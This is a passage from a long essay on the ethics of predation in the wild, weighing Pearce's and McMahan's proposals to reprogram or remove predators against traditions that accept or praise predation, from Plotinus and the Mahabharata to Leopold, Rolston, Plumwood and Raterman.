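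Pearce is a utilitarian, so he judges actions by how much happiness and suffering they produce, whoever feels it. But his argument starts from a weaker assumption, that a world without involuntary pain would be better than this one, other things being equal. Most of the disagreement about predators is over whether other things would be equal.

### Contraceptives or new instincts

Pearce applied his view to carnivores in 2009 in the essay *Reprogramming Predators*, which he published on the website of his group, BLTC Research, and last updated in 2015. His plan first requires humans to stop eating animals. He doubts that moral argument will persuade enough people, so he relies on meat grown from cells becoming as cheap and tasty as ordinary meat. Lions would still kill other animals, and Pearce thinks a zebra can suffer as much as a human toddler. He points out that people put down a dog that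 kills a toddler but show a lion killing a zebra as evening entertainment.

Pearce describes two ways of dealing with wild carnivores. The first is to give all of them long-acting contraceptives. The living animals would keep hunting until they died, but no more would be born. A computer-controlled system would give contraceptives to some of the zebra, buffalo and wildebeest to keep their numbers from rising.

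The second is to keep the carnivores but change their behavior. Researchers have steered rats by stimulating the pleasure centers of their brains through electrodes, and Pearce suggests that similar implants, with cameras and satellite tracking, could reward a lion for leaving zebras alone. Genetic changes could make the new behavior permanent. Pearce's example of what a lion might become is Kamunyak, a lioness in Kenya who adopted at least six oryx calves between 2002 and 2004 and guarded them against leopards and other lions. At least once, she let a calf's mother feed it. Prey could also lose their fear, as rodents do when infected with the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which makes them seek out the smell of cats.

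A lion that no longer hunts still needs to eat. Pearce would supply cultured meat, unless geneticists could alter the lion's digestive system as well. That change would let lions feed themselves, whereas people would have to keep delivering cultured meat for as long as such lions existed.

Pearce says he does not blame lions, which must eat other animals to survive and do not understand what they do to a zebra. Yet he calls predators "serial killers" and compares the appeal of big cats to the fascination of SS uniforms. He also asks whether cats are ideal life-forms when other animals could use the space and food. That question is uncomfortably close to Moore's talk of criminal races, although Pearce asks it about humans too and expects them to rewrite their own genes.

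Some object that a lion that never hunts is no longer a true lion, but Pearce asks why a nature that causes terrible suffering should be exempt from change. He says about a third of all lion cubs die because males kill the cubs of rivals they defeat, so lions would benefit too. In *Extinction versus Reprogramming*, his replies to readers of a reprint, Pearce (2012) asks whether a naked ape that puts on clothes is still a naked ape, and whether it matters. He calls reprogramming a "bioconservative" strategy because people who enjoy lions would still have some to look at.

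One of those readers asked Pearce why we should not simply engineer prey that feel no pain once a predator catches them. Pearce did not rule this out, but he thought that treating every feeling creature's life as sacred would lead to a happier civilization than painless killing would. He accepted that he still had to argue for this.

The task is also larger than Pearce suggests. He says that most vertebrate species are vegetarian and that only a minority of all species are carnivorous predators, but Román-Palacios and colleagues counted most animal species as carnivores. Many of those eat insects or plankton rather than large mammals, but Pearce hopes eventually to look after insects as well. He treats tapeworms and cockroaches as easy cases because few people would miss them. Few people would miss parasitic wasps either, but without them something else would have to limit the enormous numbers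 of plant-eating insects they kill.

### Elephants at $5,000 a head

Pearce has given two quite different timetables for reprogramming predators. In the 2009 essay, he says the technical knowledge is probably a few decades away at most. In *A Welfare State For Elephants?*, a BLTC study he wrote three years later, he says such changes are probably not on the horizon for a century or more. Politics may explain part of the gap, since he expects public attachment to nature as it is to delay the changes long after the technology exists.

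The elephant study also contains his most detailed cost breakdown. He estimates that lifelong care for all of Africa's wild elephants, then about 500,000, would cost between two and three billion dollars a year. At $2.5 billion, that is $5,000 an elephant. The money would pay for vaccinations, treatment of broken bones, food in droughts, contraception, and false teeth, because an elephant that lives long enough wears out its last set of molars and starves. Most elephants would need only tracking, vaccines and contraceptives, at a few hundred dollars each.

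Pearce calls these back-of-an-envelope figures, and he chose elephants partly because they are an easy case. They are large, few and herbivorous, and adults have almost no natural predators, so helping them would not starve other animals. Lions would also need a new diet, and mice would be far harder to find and treat. The estimate shows that a rich country could afford to look after one popular species, which is a much smaller task than managing a food web.

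### How fast an unhunted herd grows

The reindeer of St. Matthew Island show why both of Pearce's options depend on contraceptives for the prey. The island's only native land predator was the arctic fox, and people killed just 105 of the reindeer. Miller and colleagues calculate that the herd grew by an average of 32% a year for 19 years. At that rate, the 6,000 reindeer of 1963 would have become about 96,000 after another decade, or roughly 290 per square kilometre. Instead the herd collapsed to 42. Only one survivor was male, and the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer* reports that he was probably infertile. The herd later died out.

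A hypothetical herd shows how much contraception would be needed to prevent such growth. Suppose that 1,000 deer produce 420 fawns a year, while illness, cold and accidents kill 100 deer and wolves kill another 320, so the herd stays at 1,000. Without the wolves, it would grow by 32% in a year, like the reindeer. Contraception would have to prevent 320 of the 420 births, or about three in four, to keep the herd stable. If it prevented only half, the herd would grow by 11% a year and double in less than seven years. If a war or a budget cut interrupted a successful program for five years, the herd could quadruple in that time.

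Successful contraception would prevent 320 deaths from wolves each year. It would also lengthen the average deer's life from about two and a half years to ten, because 100 deer would be born and 100 would die each year, instead of 420. Far fewer deer would die young, and early death is what most worries Horta and others about life in the wild. But more deer would grow old, and deaths from illness would probably rise. This would still be a large improvement if a longer life is usually a better one, though most of the fawns that wolves would have eaten would never exist.

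Elephant herds grow more slowly. Pearce says that in good conditions they increase by 4% to 5% a year, so their numbers would take 14 to 18 years to double, and managers would have more time to correct a mistake.

### Carnivores that became plant-eaters

In 2024 Pearce and five co-authors developed the second of his options in *Nature without Suffering* (Bruers, Davis et al. 2024). They call it herbivorization, and define it as turning carnivorous species into plant-eating ones through changes to their offspring. Living lions, for example, would stay the same, but each generation of cubs would be born slightly better suited to eating plants, with different teeth, guts and appetites, until the species no longer needed or wanted to kill. The paper suggests gene editing, selective breeding and gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population faster than ordinary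 inheritance allows. It also raises the possibility of engineering more nutritious plants.

They prefer herbivorization to painless killing because the predators could go on living, breeding and raising young. They also prefer it to sterilization because the species would survive, which matters to people who like watching bears and may help keep ecosystems stable. It would also be easier to undo if a world without predation turned out badly, since people might be able to make the animals carnivorous again but might not know how to bring back an extinct species. For these reasons, they expect herbivorization to win more public support than extinction.

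The main disadvantage of herbivorization is that it would be slower than killing predators. The philosopher Ben Bramble has argued for killing them painlessly, partly because this would protect prey sooner. Bruers and colleagues accept that herbivorization would take longer, and in the meantime would feed predators with robots that look like prey, run away and release cultured meat when caught. They do not want to rely on robots forever, because someone would have to repair and refill them, and if human civilization collapsed, the predators would start hunting again. A species that had become herbivorous would keep eating plants without supervision, at least until carnivores evolved again.

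Evolution has already turned many carnivores into plant-eaters. The team's examples include the giant panda, the red panda and the kinkajou, all in the same order of mammals as lions and wolves. Triceratops also had meat-eating ancestors, as did some plant-eating lizards and fish and a jumping spider that now lives mostly on plants. Every plant-eating mammal, bird and reptile ultimately descends from a predatory fish.

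These cases show that a lineage can make the change, but it took a very long time, and nobody had to keep the intermediate animals healthy. The giant panda has eaten bamboo for at least two million years and still has the short gut of a meat-eater. It digests only about a fifth of what it eats, so it spends most of the day eating. A half-converted lion might be worse off, with too little taste for meat to hunt well and a gut that couldn't extract enough from leaves to keep it alive. The team wants scientists to release animals only when confident of the results, which would mean years of experiments on captive predators. They admit that some of these animals would suffer and die, but argue that predation causes far more deaths.

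Former predators would add to the animals eating plants, while the prey would no longer have anything hunting them. Bruers and colleagues answer this worry in several ways:

- Contraception could limit the numbers of every plant-eater, including the new ones.
- Geneticists could design former predators to eat plants that few other animals use. On land, animals eat less than 20% of plant matter.
- Large animals with broad diets often eat the commonest plants, which leaves more room for rare ones.
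- Some animals, such as voles, breed less when they are crowded.

They also point out that predators already live off plants indirectly. Roughly a tenth of the energy at one level of a food chain passes to the next, so a lion that gets 10 units of energy from zebras is living on about 100 units of grass. If it could digest grass itself, it might need only 20 or 30. But this would save grass only if the zebras it would have eaten were never born, because if they lived and bred, they would eat more than the lion saved.

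The team also says that elephants, rhinos and hippos have few predators but generally do not outgrow their food supply, so predation cannot be necessary to limit animal numbers. In his elephant study, however, Pearce says that food shortages limit elephant numbers when people neither shoot the animals nor control their breeding, and he calls their natural growth ecologically unsustainable. Elephants thus show that an ecosystem can manage without predators hunting its largest plant-eaters, but they weaken the team's argument because hunger may limit numbers instead.

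Bruers and colleagues say that damage like that on the predator-free Venezuelan islands varies from place to place and often fades, and that no known law of ecology rules out a stable world of only plants and plant-eaters. They call the evidence "too preliminary to draw strong conclusions", which seems right. They also ask critics who think that less predation would make things worse whether more would make them better. If critics say no, they imply that nature happens to have settled on the best amount for animals, although evolution does not aim at that. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present balance is ideal, but it does not help much with the worry about accidents, because someone can doubt that the balance is ideal and still fear that a clumsy intervention would make it worse.

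### What people have done so far

Contraception for wild animals already exists on a small scale. Delsink, van Altena and colleagues (2007), in *Implementing immunocontraception in free-ranging African elephants at Makalali conservancy*, describe the use of a contraceptive vaccine on elephants in a South African reserve. They wanted a method that did not require catching or moving the same animals every year. Wild Animal Initiative's *Wildlife contraception and welfare* lists newer products, including one for pigeons and geese and one for rats. Researchers have mostly given up on steroid hormones because they were expensive, toxic and hard to deliver. Surgery is invasive and often costs more per animal.

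Eckerström Liedholm, Hecht and Elliott, in *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception*, argue that contraception could help untreated animals too, because a smaller population leaves more food for each animal. Their case is theoretical, though it fits the invented deer. None of this work turns a carnivore into a plant-eater. In the nearest experiment, scientists bred bank voles, which eat both plants and animals, to be more predatory rather than less.

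Pearce has continued to promote his larger plan, including in a 2025 presentation called *Blueprint for a Pan-Species Welfare State*. Scientists who study wild animals' welfare are mostly working on smaller problems. Recent papers listed by the Wild Animal Initiative include a 2026 article on how animals' emotional states affect their response to a changing environment, and a 2025 design for a trap that researchers can close from a distance to catch only the songbird they want. Fully converting predators would require knowledge of how animals feel, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the change had made them happier.

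### McMahan's argument

McMahan is less interested in how to change predators than in whether anyone should want to. McMahan (2010), in *The Meat Eaters*, an essay for the New York Times, says that if he had designed the world, no conscious creature would have had to kill another to survive. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suffering is bad for an animal whether a human or another animal causes it.
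2. People therefore have a moral reason to prevent it when they can, although their reason not to cause it themselves is stronger.
3. Predation causes an immense amount of suffering and violent death.
4. The value of keeping existing carnivorous species does not outweigh the value of preventing that suffering.
5. So if plant-eating species could replace carnivorous ones without an upheaval that did more harm than predation does, people would have a reason to want every carnivorous species to die out.

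McMahan's conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a person can have a reason to want something and a better reason to leave it alone. He says that people may have no duty to protect wild prey, and he thinks their first duty is to stop tormenting animals on farms. He also says it would be unwise to try to end predation with present knowledge, because any attempt might have catastrophic effects that nobody could foresee. One of the milder possibilities is that plant-eaters would multiply and die slowly of hunger and disease.

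Five years later, in *The Moral Problem of Predation*, a longer version of the argument, McMahan adds that the question already matters in a few places. Only several hundred Siberian tigers remain, so whatever their decline did to the forest has already happened. He thinks that if people can either let the tigers die out or repopulate the region with them, the suffering of deer and boar counts in favour of letting them die out. He makes an exception if other predators would eat the same prey instead, as seems to have happened in some of the British cases where people removed only birds of prey.

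His other example is Isle Royale in Lake Superior, where moose were multiplying and inbreeding had nearly wiped out the wolves. Ecologists wanted to bring in more wolves to protect the island's plants. McMahan noted that they had not mentioned the effect on the moose, and said that contraception would be better than wolves once a suitable method existed. The United States National Park Service moved 19 wolves to the island in 2018 and 2019. This is compatible with McMahan's view, because he had accepted that without a good contraceptive, starvation might be even worse for the moose than predation.

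### Playing God and losing the tiger

McMahan expected readers to accuse him of playing God. His first reply is that people make this charge only against those who change nature on purpose and for a moral reason. Humans are driving thousands of species to extinction by accident, and few people call that playing God. His second reply is that there is no God whose place anyone could take. Believers will not accept that, so his later argument is more useful. Most believers think a person may stop a murderer without usurping God's right to judge, and he asks why stopping a predator should be different. A believer could answer that God made tigers hunt but did not make people murder, but would then have to explain why God wanted tigers to hunt, which is the old problem of theodicy.

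The secular version of the charge is that people know too little to manage nature and tend to overrate what they know. McMahan already allows for this by requiring people to wait until they can predict the results with a high degree of confidence, but they might feel confident before they should.

He finds the value of species harder to deal with. Many people think the extinction of tigers would be a loss even if no individual tiger suffered from it. In 2010 McMahan questioned this, arguing that species have no sharp boundaries. Biologists often define a species by its members' ability to breed with one another, but he sees no reason why that ability should give donkeys, as a group, a special value that mules lack. The philosopher Paula Casal replied in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: The Meat Eaters* (2010), a forum on his essay, that one island or friendship can also be hard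 to tell from another, and nobody thinks this makes islands or friendships worthless. Casal is right, because something can be valuable without having clear boundaries.

His argument about replacement is better. New species have replaced old ones throughout the history of life. If a new species could never make up for the loss of an old one, it would have been better for the earliest species to have survived and for later ones, including humans, never to have appeared. Few people believe that. But someone could accept that a new species can sometimes make up for an old one and still regret replacing the tiger with another grazing animal.

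By 2015 McMahan had conceded that species probably have some value of their own, and argued only that other things can outweigh it. He imagines a rare carnivore that plays no part in its ecosystem and eats only people. Hardly anyone would say that people must let it go on eating them so that the species can survive. If human suffering can outweigh the value of a species, he argues, then enough animal suffering can too. This seems sound, but it doesn't establish how much deer would have to suffer to justify losing tigers, and McMahan admits that nobody knows how to measure the value of a species.

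### Objections that remain

McMahan answered his critics in *Predators* (2010), nine days after the essay appeared. *Tigers all the way down* (2010), a blog post from the same week, lists the four complaints he addressed: that plant-eaters would starve, that humans should be the first to go extinct, that he had forgotten the suffering of plants, and that he had forgotten the suffering of microbes and insects. Gompertz had already considered the second complaint. McMahan's later answer to it is that humans, unlike tigers, can decide to stop eating other animals.

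McMahan says that the pain of a deer killed by a wolf is bad and that people have a reason to prevent it, as they have a reason to help earthquake victims. One reader, commenting under the National Humanities Center's *The Meat Eaters*, objected that suffering is a moral problem only when someone is responsible for it, so a wolf does nothing immoral by killing. But McMahan does not claim that the wolf is immoral.

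Biologists in the forum raised a more serious difficulty. A region full of animals that nothing hunts would be an ideal place for a new predator to evolve or move in, and any animal that escaped the contraceptives would leave more descendants than the rest. Natural selection would therefore keep undermining the plan. McMahan replied that people able to remove predators safely could probably deal with this too. Perhaps they could, but they would have to keep doing so indefinitely.

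Casal also asked why anyone should single out predation. Animals also suffer from hunger, disease and fights with their own kind, and a predator often spares its prey a slower death. If people had divine powers, she suggested, they could put a sedative in the predator's saliva instead of ending predation. McMahan agrees that people have reason to prevent other kinds of suffering too. Bruers and colleagues cite a figure of 55% for the share of land vertebrate deaths caused by predators. Ending predation completely would therefore leave the other causes of death, some of which would kill more animals.

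The philosopher David Benatar thought McMahan had not gone far enough. Without predators, billions of animals would grow old and sick with no medicine, so Benatar concluded that people have reason to desire the extinction of every conscious animal, including humans, though not to kill them. McMahan cannot easily dismiss this. When Horta argued in the same forum that most wild lives contain more suffering than pleasure, McMahan said his own view was closest to Horta's, although he lacked the expertise to be confident. But if most wild lives are bad, replacing a few carnivores with a larger number of plant-eaters could increase total suffering, and the extinction of all wild animals would then look better than the removal of predators alone.

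His proposal therefore makes sense only if the new plant-eaters would live well, which depends heavily on how many are born. A world where a few deer are born and most grow up would meet this requirement much better than one where thousands of fawns starve. On McMahan's premises, ending predation probably always requires fertility control, though he never insists that it does.

The environmental philosopher Ned Hettinger suggested that people admire predators partly for the way they hunt, so a gentle animal that merely looked like a panther might have lost much of what made it worth keeping. This objection applies more to Pearce, who planned to keep lions for people to look at, than to McMahan, who was prepared to lose them. Other philosophers have gone further and defended predation itself as good.

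### Nussbaum and the tiger's ball

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum agrees with McMahan that predation is bad for the prey but wants much less done about it. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she argues that justice requires giving each animal the chance to live a life natural to its species. This raises a problem, since tigers naturally hunt and gazelles naturally try to escape. McMahan quotes her remark that torture is just as bad for a gazelle when a tiger inflicts it as when a human does. She thinks people therefore have similar reasons to prevent it, if they can do so without causing greater harm.

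Nussbaum avoids the problem by separating the tiger's need to use its instincts from the killing itself. Her example is the Bronx Zoo, where keepers gave a tiger a large ball on a rope, heavy enough to resist as a gazelle might, and the tiger seemed satisfied. She thinks a tiger is entitled to some such outlet, because frustration is painful, but not to an actual gazelle. She would also rather control animal numbers with contraception than with wolves or hunters.

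A ball on a rope can replace hunting in a zoo because keepers feed the predators. Nussbaum does not want to turn the wild into a zoo, and in *Justice for Animals* (2023) she objects to keeping predators and prey in separate enclosures. She also objects to safari companies that sell the sight of a kill as entertainment. Bruers and colleagues think their robot prey would meet her objection to enclosures, because predators could chase it without fences. They borrow her hope that "the supplanting of the natural by the just" will one day bring species into cooperation. But she offers this as a very distant ideal, and her practical advice concerns animals already in human care and harm that people can prevent without large risks.

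Nussbaum's caution makes her view easier to accept than McMahan's, but, like his, it depends on whether intervention would do harm. If people learned to protect gazelles safely, without fences and without leaving tigers frustrated or hungry, she would have little reason to object.

### Isaiah without God

Pearce's *Reprogramming Predators* opens with Isaiah's verse about the wolf and the lamb, beside a picture of a lion with a young antelope. He later asks what would follow if Isaiah were right, and whether a compassionate God would want people to preserve suffering once they could end it. He also appeals to the Buddha, the Jain ideal of ahimsa and the mercy of God in the Qur'an, because he wants believers to see his plan as implied by their own traditions. He also quotes a line from Isaiah 66 that likens killing an ox to killing a man, but the passage is about worshippers whose sacrifices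 God rejects and is not a general objection to killing oxen.

McMahan uses Isaiah more playfully. He says that people who want to count as civilized should begin by eating straw like the ox, "or at least the moral equivalent of straw". He describes the genetic conversion of carnivores as a fulfilment of the prophecy, and in 2015 he warned readers not to dismiss Isaiah's gifts as a prophet, since the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called atomic power "moonshine" in 1933. Yet his essay's conclusion concerns extinction, whereas the wolf in Isaiah survives. Of the two rabbis who argued over Leviticus, McMahan is closer to Yehuda, who expected God to remove harmful beasts, while Pearce's later work is closer to Shimon, who expected God to make them harmless.

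Neither Pearce nor McMahan relies on God to end predation. In Isaiah, the animals change because the earth is full of the knowledge of the Lord, and the prophet did not have to explain how a lion would digest straw because believers could trust God to take care of it. Pearce and McMahan have to explain what lions would eat, how many gazelles would be born and who would pay for the contraceptives. They must also consider what happens to animals during the change. Isaiah's lamb is safe as soon as the new age begins, but under the plan of Bruers and colleagues, some wolves would die in laboratories and many generations of lambs would still die before wolves could live on grass.

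Readers can also admire a prophecy without being responsible for it. Wesley could promise that songbirds would stop eating flies and leave it to God to change them. Once people believe they could change songbirds themselves, they may have to defend their decision, whether they make the change or not. Bruers and colleagues want to be able to turn lions back into hunters if the plan goes wrong, a precaution Isaiah didn't need because he expected God to make the change.

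## Traditions that accept or praise predation

Many people have accepted predation or thought it good. The poets of Psalm 104 and Job admired God for feeding lions, Aquinas thought the universe was better with lions in it, and Paley valued predators for keeping down the numbers of their prey. Others have accepted predation because they deny that being eaten really harms an animal, or because they admit the harm but see no good reason to complain about it.

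### An actor who changes costume

Plotinus, who taught philosophy in Rome in the third century AD, believed that a divine Reason orders the universe. He admits in the *Enneads* that this is hard to reconcile with a world in which animals eat each other and people fight "without rest, without truce". He gives two main answers. The first is that no living thing could last for ever even if nothing killed it, so its death may as well be useful to others. The second is that a creature that is eaten comes back in a new form. He compares its death to a murder in a play, after which the actor changes costume and returns in another role.

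The first answer resembles Paley's point that animals must die of something, and it also fails to explain why so many die young. The second depends on rebirth, but Buddhists who also believed in rebirth concluded nearly the opposite, that animals which devour one another deserve pity. Plotinus asks whether anything is really lost, whereas the Buddhists were thinking of pain and fear. An antelope feels the teeth of the animal that kills it, unlike an actor who plays a murdered king and is not hurt by the knife.

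Plotinus replies that only the outer shadow of a person grieves, and that tears do not prove anything is wrong, since children cry over nothing. He applies this to people too, and says we should watch murders and the sacking of cities as if they were scenes in a play. This is consistent, but anyone who rejects the argument for human victims can hardly rely on it for animals killed by predators. Plotinus did not take predators as a model for his own life, since his student Porphyry reports that he would not eat meat, even from farm animals.

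### The butcher of Mithila

The *Mahabharata Vana Parva*, or *The Forest*, is the third book of the Sanskrit epic that also tells of King Ushinara and the hawk. In one of its stories, a brahmin named Kaushika kills a crane with an angry look, and a housewife sends him to learn about virtue from a butcher in the city of Mithila. Kaushika finds the man selling venison and buffalo meat and tells him that his trade is cruel. The butcher answers that he inherited it, sells only animals that others have killed, and never eats meat himself. (A little later he speaks of animals that he has killed.)

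His main argument is that nobody lives without doing harm, not even a sage who has vowed to be harmless. Farmers kill countless creatures with the plough, and grains of rice are alive too. People trample small animals when they walk and destroy others even in their sleep, and fish eat fish. He says the men who first commanded people to harm nothing did not know these facts.

This is a good reply to a brahmin who has just killed a crane, and to anyone else who claims to be perfectly innocent. But it does not show that all harms are equal, since someone who cannot avoid crushing ants can still avoid killing a buffalo. The butcher does not believe all harms are equal either. He calls his own deeds very cruel, counts harmlessness among the highest virtues, and says that the careful sage does less harm than other people. He accepts killing as a condition of life without praising it.

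In a later book of the epic, the warrior Arjuna uses predation to persuade his brother, who is sick of killing after a war, to rule as king. He excuses killing as a law set by the gods, under which the mongoose eats mice, the cat eats the mongoose, the dog eats the cat and the leopard eats the dog. Yet in the same speech he also treats predation as a disaster that governments exist to prevent, warning that without a king's punishments, the strong would prey on the weak like fish.

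### Lambs and birds of prey

In the first essay of *On the Genealogy of Morals* (1887), the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche says it is no surprise that lambs resent birds of prey. In his fable, the lambs decide that the birds are evil and that whoever is least like a bird of prey must be good. The birds bear the lambs no grudge because they find them delicious.

Nietzsche thinks it is absurd to expect strength not to act as strength. People talk as if lightning were separate from its flash. In the same way, he says, they imagine that a strong creature has a neutral self behind its actions, which could have chosen to be gentle. He thinks the weak need this illusion so that they can blame the strong and take credit for being harmless, even though they had no choice.

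Nietzsche's lambs stand for people. He is attacking Christian morality, which he traces to the resentment that the powerless felt towards aristocrats. Applied to actual eagles, his argument is right that they are not to blame for killing lambs, and Regan, Pearce and McMahan all agree that a predator does nothing immoral. But an event can be bad without being anyone's fault, and people still try to prevent the harm from such events, for example by putting up lightning rods.

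Resentment also explains very little of the concern described so far. Wesley and McMahan spoke up for animals much weaker than themselves, and neither was afraid of the predators. Even if a critic of predation did resent the strong, being eaten would be just as bad for the lamb.

### Wolves that hunt for people

Unlike most of these writers, the Koyukon, an Athabaskan people of the Alaskan interior, depended on hunting. The American anthropologist Richard Nelson lived in Koyukon villages in the 1970s and described their view of animals in *Make Prayers to the Raven* (1983). They told him of a Distant Time, when animals were human and spoke a human language. A wolf-person lived among people then and hunted with them. When they parted, they agreed that wolves would sometimes kill game for people or drive it towards them, in return for favours people had done the wolves.

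The Koyukon believe that animals have spirits, which notice how people talk about them and treat their remains. A disrespectful hunter may lose his luck. The Koyukon consider the spirits of wolves and bears especially powerful, so they treat these animals' bodies with particular care, but they also trapped wolves for their fur.

Anyone who calls the wolf's way of life a flaw in the world is saying the same about the Koyukon hunter's. This is uncomfortable for philosophers who can easily buy other food, because nobody could have survived a winter in the Alaskan interior on local plants alone. The comparison is weaker where people or predators have something else to eat. The story also describes a bargain between wolves and human hunters that excludes the moose they hunt.

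### The wolf and the mountain

Aldo Leopold (1887–1948), an American forester and lifelong hunter, at first wanted wolves gone. He thought that fewer wolves meant more deer, so no wolves would mean a hunters' paradise. In an essay in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), he recalls eating lunch with companions on a cliff in the Southwest when a wolf crossed the river below and her grown pups ran to greet her. The men fired into the pack, and Leopold reached the old wolf in time to see "a fierce green fire" dying in her eyes. He writes that he then sensed that neither the wolf nor the mountain agreed with his view.

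Leopold's change of mind took much longer than the essay suggests. He shot the wolf in 1909, and in 1920 he was still telling game managers that they had to catch the last wolf and mountain lion in New Mexico. He was persuaded later, when he saw state after state kill its wolves and the deer then strip the bushes and young trees and starve. He wrote that when wolves kill a buck, the herd can replace it in two or three years, but a range ruined by too many deer may not recover in as many decades.

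Leopold went on to propose a "land ethic", under which an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic ...", meaning the soil, water, plants and animals of a place taken together. Regan called this environmental fascism. If the good of the community can justify the death of a deer, he argued, it could also justify killing people, who do far more damage. J. Baird Callicott, who developed Leopold's ethic, answered that duties to the land add to older duties to people and do not cancel them. This answer protects people, but Callicott must then explain why a deer's own interests should not protect it in a similar way.

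The starvation of deer is a better reason to keep wolves, at least for someone who cares about individual animals. But it shows only that something has to limit the herd. An effective contraceptive would address Leopold's worry about the mountain without wolves killing deer.

### Whether the whole makes up for the part

Holmes Rolston III, an American philosopher and one of the founders of environmental ethics, valued predation for a reason that would still apply if contraceptives controlled prey numbers. He called it a "sad good". In his view, the pain is real, but millions of years of hunting shaped both the cougar and the deer. He reasoned similarly about disease. In the winter of 1981–82, an eye infection blinded bighorn sheep in Yellowstone National Park, and many starved or fell from cliffs. Rolston defended the park's decision not to treat them, partly because the survivors would pass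 on their resistance.

*Environmental Ethics, Animal Welfarism, and the Problem of Predation* (Everett, 2001) examines how Ned Hettinger used Rolston's argument against people who regret predation. According to this argument, nobody can value a product while rejecting the process essential to understanding it, so valuing human beings but not the hunting that shaped them would be like valuing the culture of the Plains tribes while rejecting their buffalo hunts.

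Everett replies that people often value something without approving of what produced it. Someone can love a child conceived through rape, be grateful that she exists, and still be horrified by the rape. Aggression and sexual dominance helped to shape our ancestors, but we don't have to admire those traits as a result. So a person can consistently say that the pain of predation is bad but that predation is good overall because of what it contributes to nature.

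This position is coherent, but the argument from the whole cannot support anything stronger. Plotinus claimed more, comparing critics of the universe to people who complain that a painting does not have beautiful colours everywhere. But prey animals, unlike patches of paint, can suffer. When a wolf feeds her pups on a deer, the benefit to the pups can outweigh the harm to the deer without making up for it to the deer.

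Even then, the benefit justifies the harm only if there is no less painful way to get it. Rolston's argument is partly about the past, and a deer born tomorrow will owe its speed to earlier wolves whether or not any wolves remain. Without wolves, its descendants would probably become slower over many generations. Rolston and McMahan disagree mainly about whether preventing that loss would justify so many painful deaths.

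### Watching the feast and being the feast

Most modern admirers of predators watch them from somewhere safe. Safety may make the thrill of watching possible, but it does not produce it in everyone. The American philosopher Ty Raterman went to the Serengeti, in East Africa, to see the wildlife migration. In *An Environmentalist's Lament on Predation* (2008), he describes tourists who are thrilled when a lion runs down a wildebeest. He was equally safe but felt only sorrow. He also quotes a zoologist's account of four hyenas that chased a bull wildebeest for three kilometres and began to eat it while it was still standing. It died ten minutes after it stopped running.

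The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood (1939–2008) was canoeing alone in the Northern Territory in February 1985 when a saltwater crocodile attacked her canoe, seized her between the legs and pulled her under. It rolled her three times before she escaped, severely injured. In her posthumous book *The Eye of the Crocodile*, Plumwood (2012) says that she first reacted with indignation. She felt that the crocodile was breaking the rules, because as a human being she was so much more than food.

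Plumwood later decided that the mistake was hers. In her view, Western people eat other animals and have killed off most of the animals that could eat them, so they come to think of themselves as minds outside the food chain. They bury their dead in strong coffins under stone slabs to keep the worms out. Plumwood thought that people should see themselves as food for other animals, rather than just watch other creatures being eaten. She came to defend the crocodile's right to eat humans who stray into its territory.

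Plumwood was a vegetarian because of what modern farming does to animals, though she did not condemn all hunting. She wrote that all living creatures are food, and also much more than food. She objected to veganism that treats every use of an animal as wrong, because she thought it removed animals from the food chain, as Western thought had already done with humans. In her view, it would be better to put humans back in.

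Plumwood and the Koyukon show that people who are themselves involved in predation can respect predators. But the Koyukon are the ones who eat, and Plumwood, who saw a "grim, relentless and deplorable world" while the crocodile had hold of her, accepted predation only after years of reflection. A wildebeest caught by hyenas has no time for such reflection. Plumwood was not hypocritical, because she asked for no exemption for humans. But her acceptance of a danger to herself does not show that the danger is acceptable for an animal that cannot agree to it.

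### Regret without a duty to act

Raterman thinks people should regard predation much as they regard earthquakes and childhood leukaemia, which are nobody's fault but which the world would be better without. He gives four reasons. Predation often causes pain. It also frustrates the prey's desires, which would be bad even if the prey felt no pain. Enjoying predation, or not caring about it, is inconsistent with being sensitive to the other suffering around us. Finally, a compassionate and gentle person would feel sorry for an animal being eaten alive.

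The first two reasons are the strongest because they concern what happens to the prey. The third is doubtful. Raterman admits that a deeply compassionate humanitarian might hardly mind when a hawk kills a mouse, and a hunter who admires wolves may be kind to his neighbours.

He sees no harm worth regretting when a predator quickly kills an animal so ill that a kind owner would have it put down. He also does not much mind when a spider eats a fly, because he sees no very good reason to think flies feel pain and doubts they have desires. The evidence on insects that Gibbons and colleagues collected in 2022 makes his view of flies harder to defend.

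Raterman still admires much about predators, but he doesn't think this makes predation good. A woman may become wiser by overcoming an addiction, and a bank robber may show courage, yet nobody concludes that addiction and bank robbery are good. Famine and disease limit human numbers, but even people who worry about overpopulation wish for some other limit. Raterman accepts Hettinger's charge that opposing predation is in a sense opposing nature, and replies that everyone who puts a screen on a window does the same. He loves lions but wishes they ate grass, just as a parent can love a child and wish he were less sickly. He thinks the same reasons make vegetarianism the ideal for people who can live healthily without meat.

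Raterman argues that none of this obliges people to stop predators. One reason is that interference is expensive and usually does harm, since the predator starves or the prey become too numerous. The economist Tyler Cowen had objected that shooting a single tiger would hardly affect the environment, and that people could at least stop spending money to help carnivores breed. Raterman grants that the expense and harm are sometimes small, but says they still justify a general reluctance to interfere.

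His other reason, which he considers more important, is that regretting something does not by itself commit a person to preventing it. A father may privately regret his adult son's choice of fiancée and say nothing, out of respect for the son's autonomy. Raterman suggests that people might owe similar respect to nature, or to an individual predator, though he would make an exception if a wolf attacked the family's puppy.

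He is right that regret and duty are separate, but the comparison does not support leaving the wildebeest to the hyenas. The son will live with the consequences of his own choice, whereas the wildebeest has not chosen anything. Respecting someone's autonomy does not normally mean letting him kill a third party.

Everett offers a better principle, which also gives Regan the distinction he needed between a child and a sheep. She thinks people have a duty to protect a creature from harm that involves no injustice only if it ordinarily needs such help to flourish according to its nature. Children cannot grow up well unless other people protect them, so someone must save a child from a mountain lion. Deer flourish without human protection, and might not flourish as deer if they had it.

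But a fawn caught by a mountain lion does not flourish, even if deer in general do. Everett could say that predation is naturally part of a deer's life, and that constant human protection would turn that life into something else. Her objection would then be to a world in which humans guard deer, and it would not obviously apply if mountain lions ate grass.

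## What people say now about suffering in the wild

Raterman felt sorrow at a kill that thrilled the tourists around him, but we can't tell from their reactions, or from the views of prophets and philosophers, what most people think. Over the past decade, researchers have asked larger groups about suffering in the wild, mostly in Britain and the United States.

### Caring and interfering

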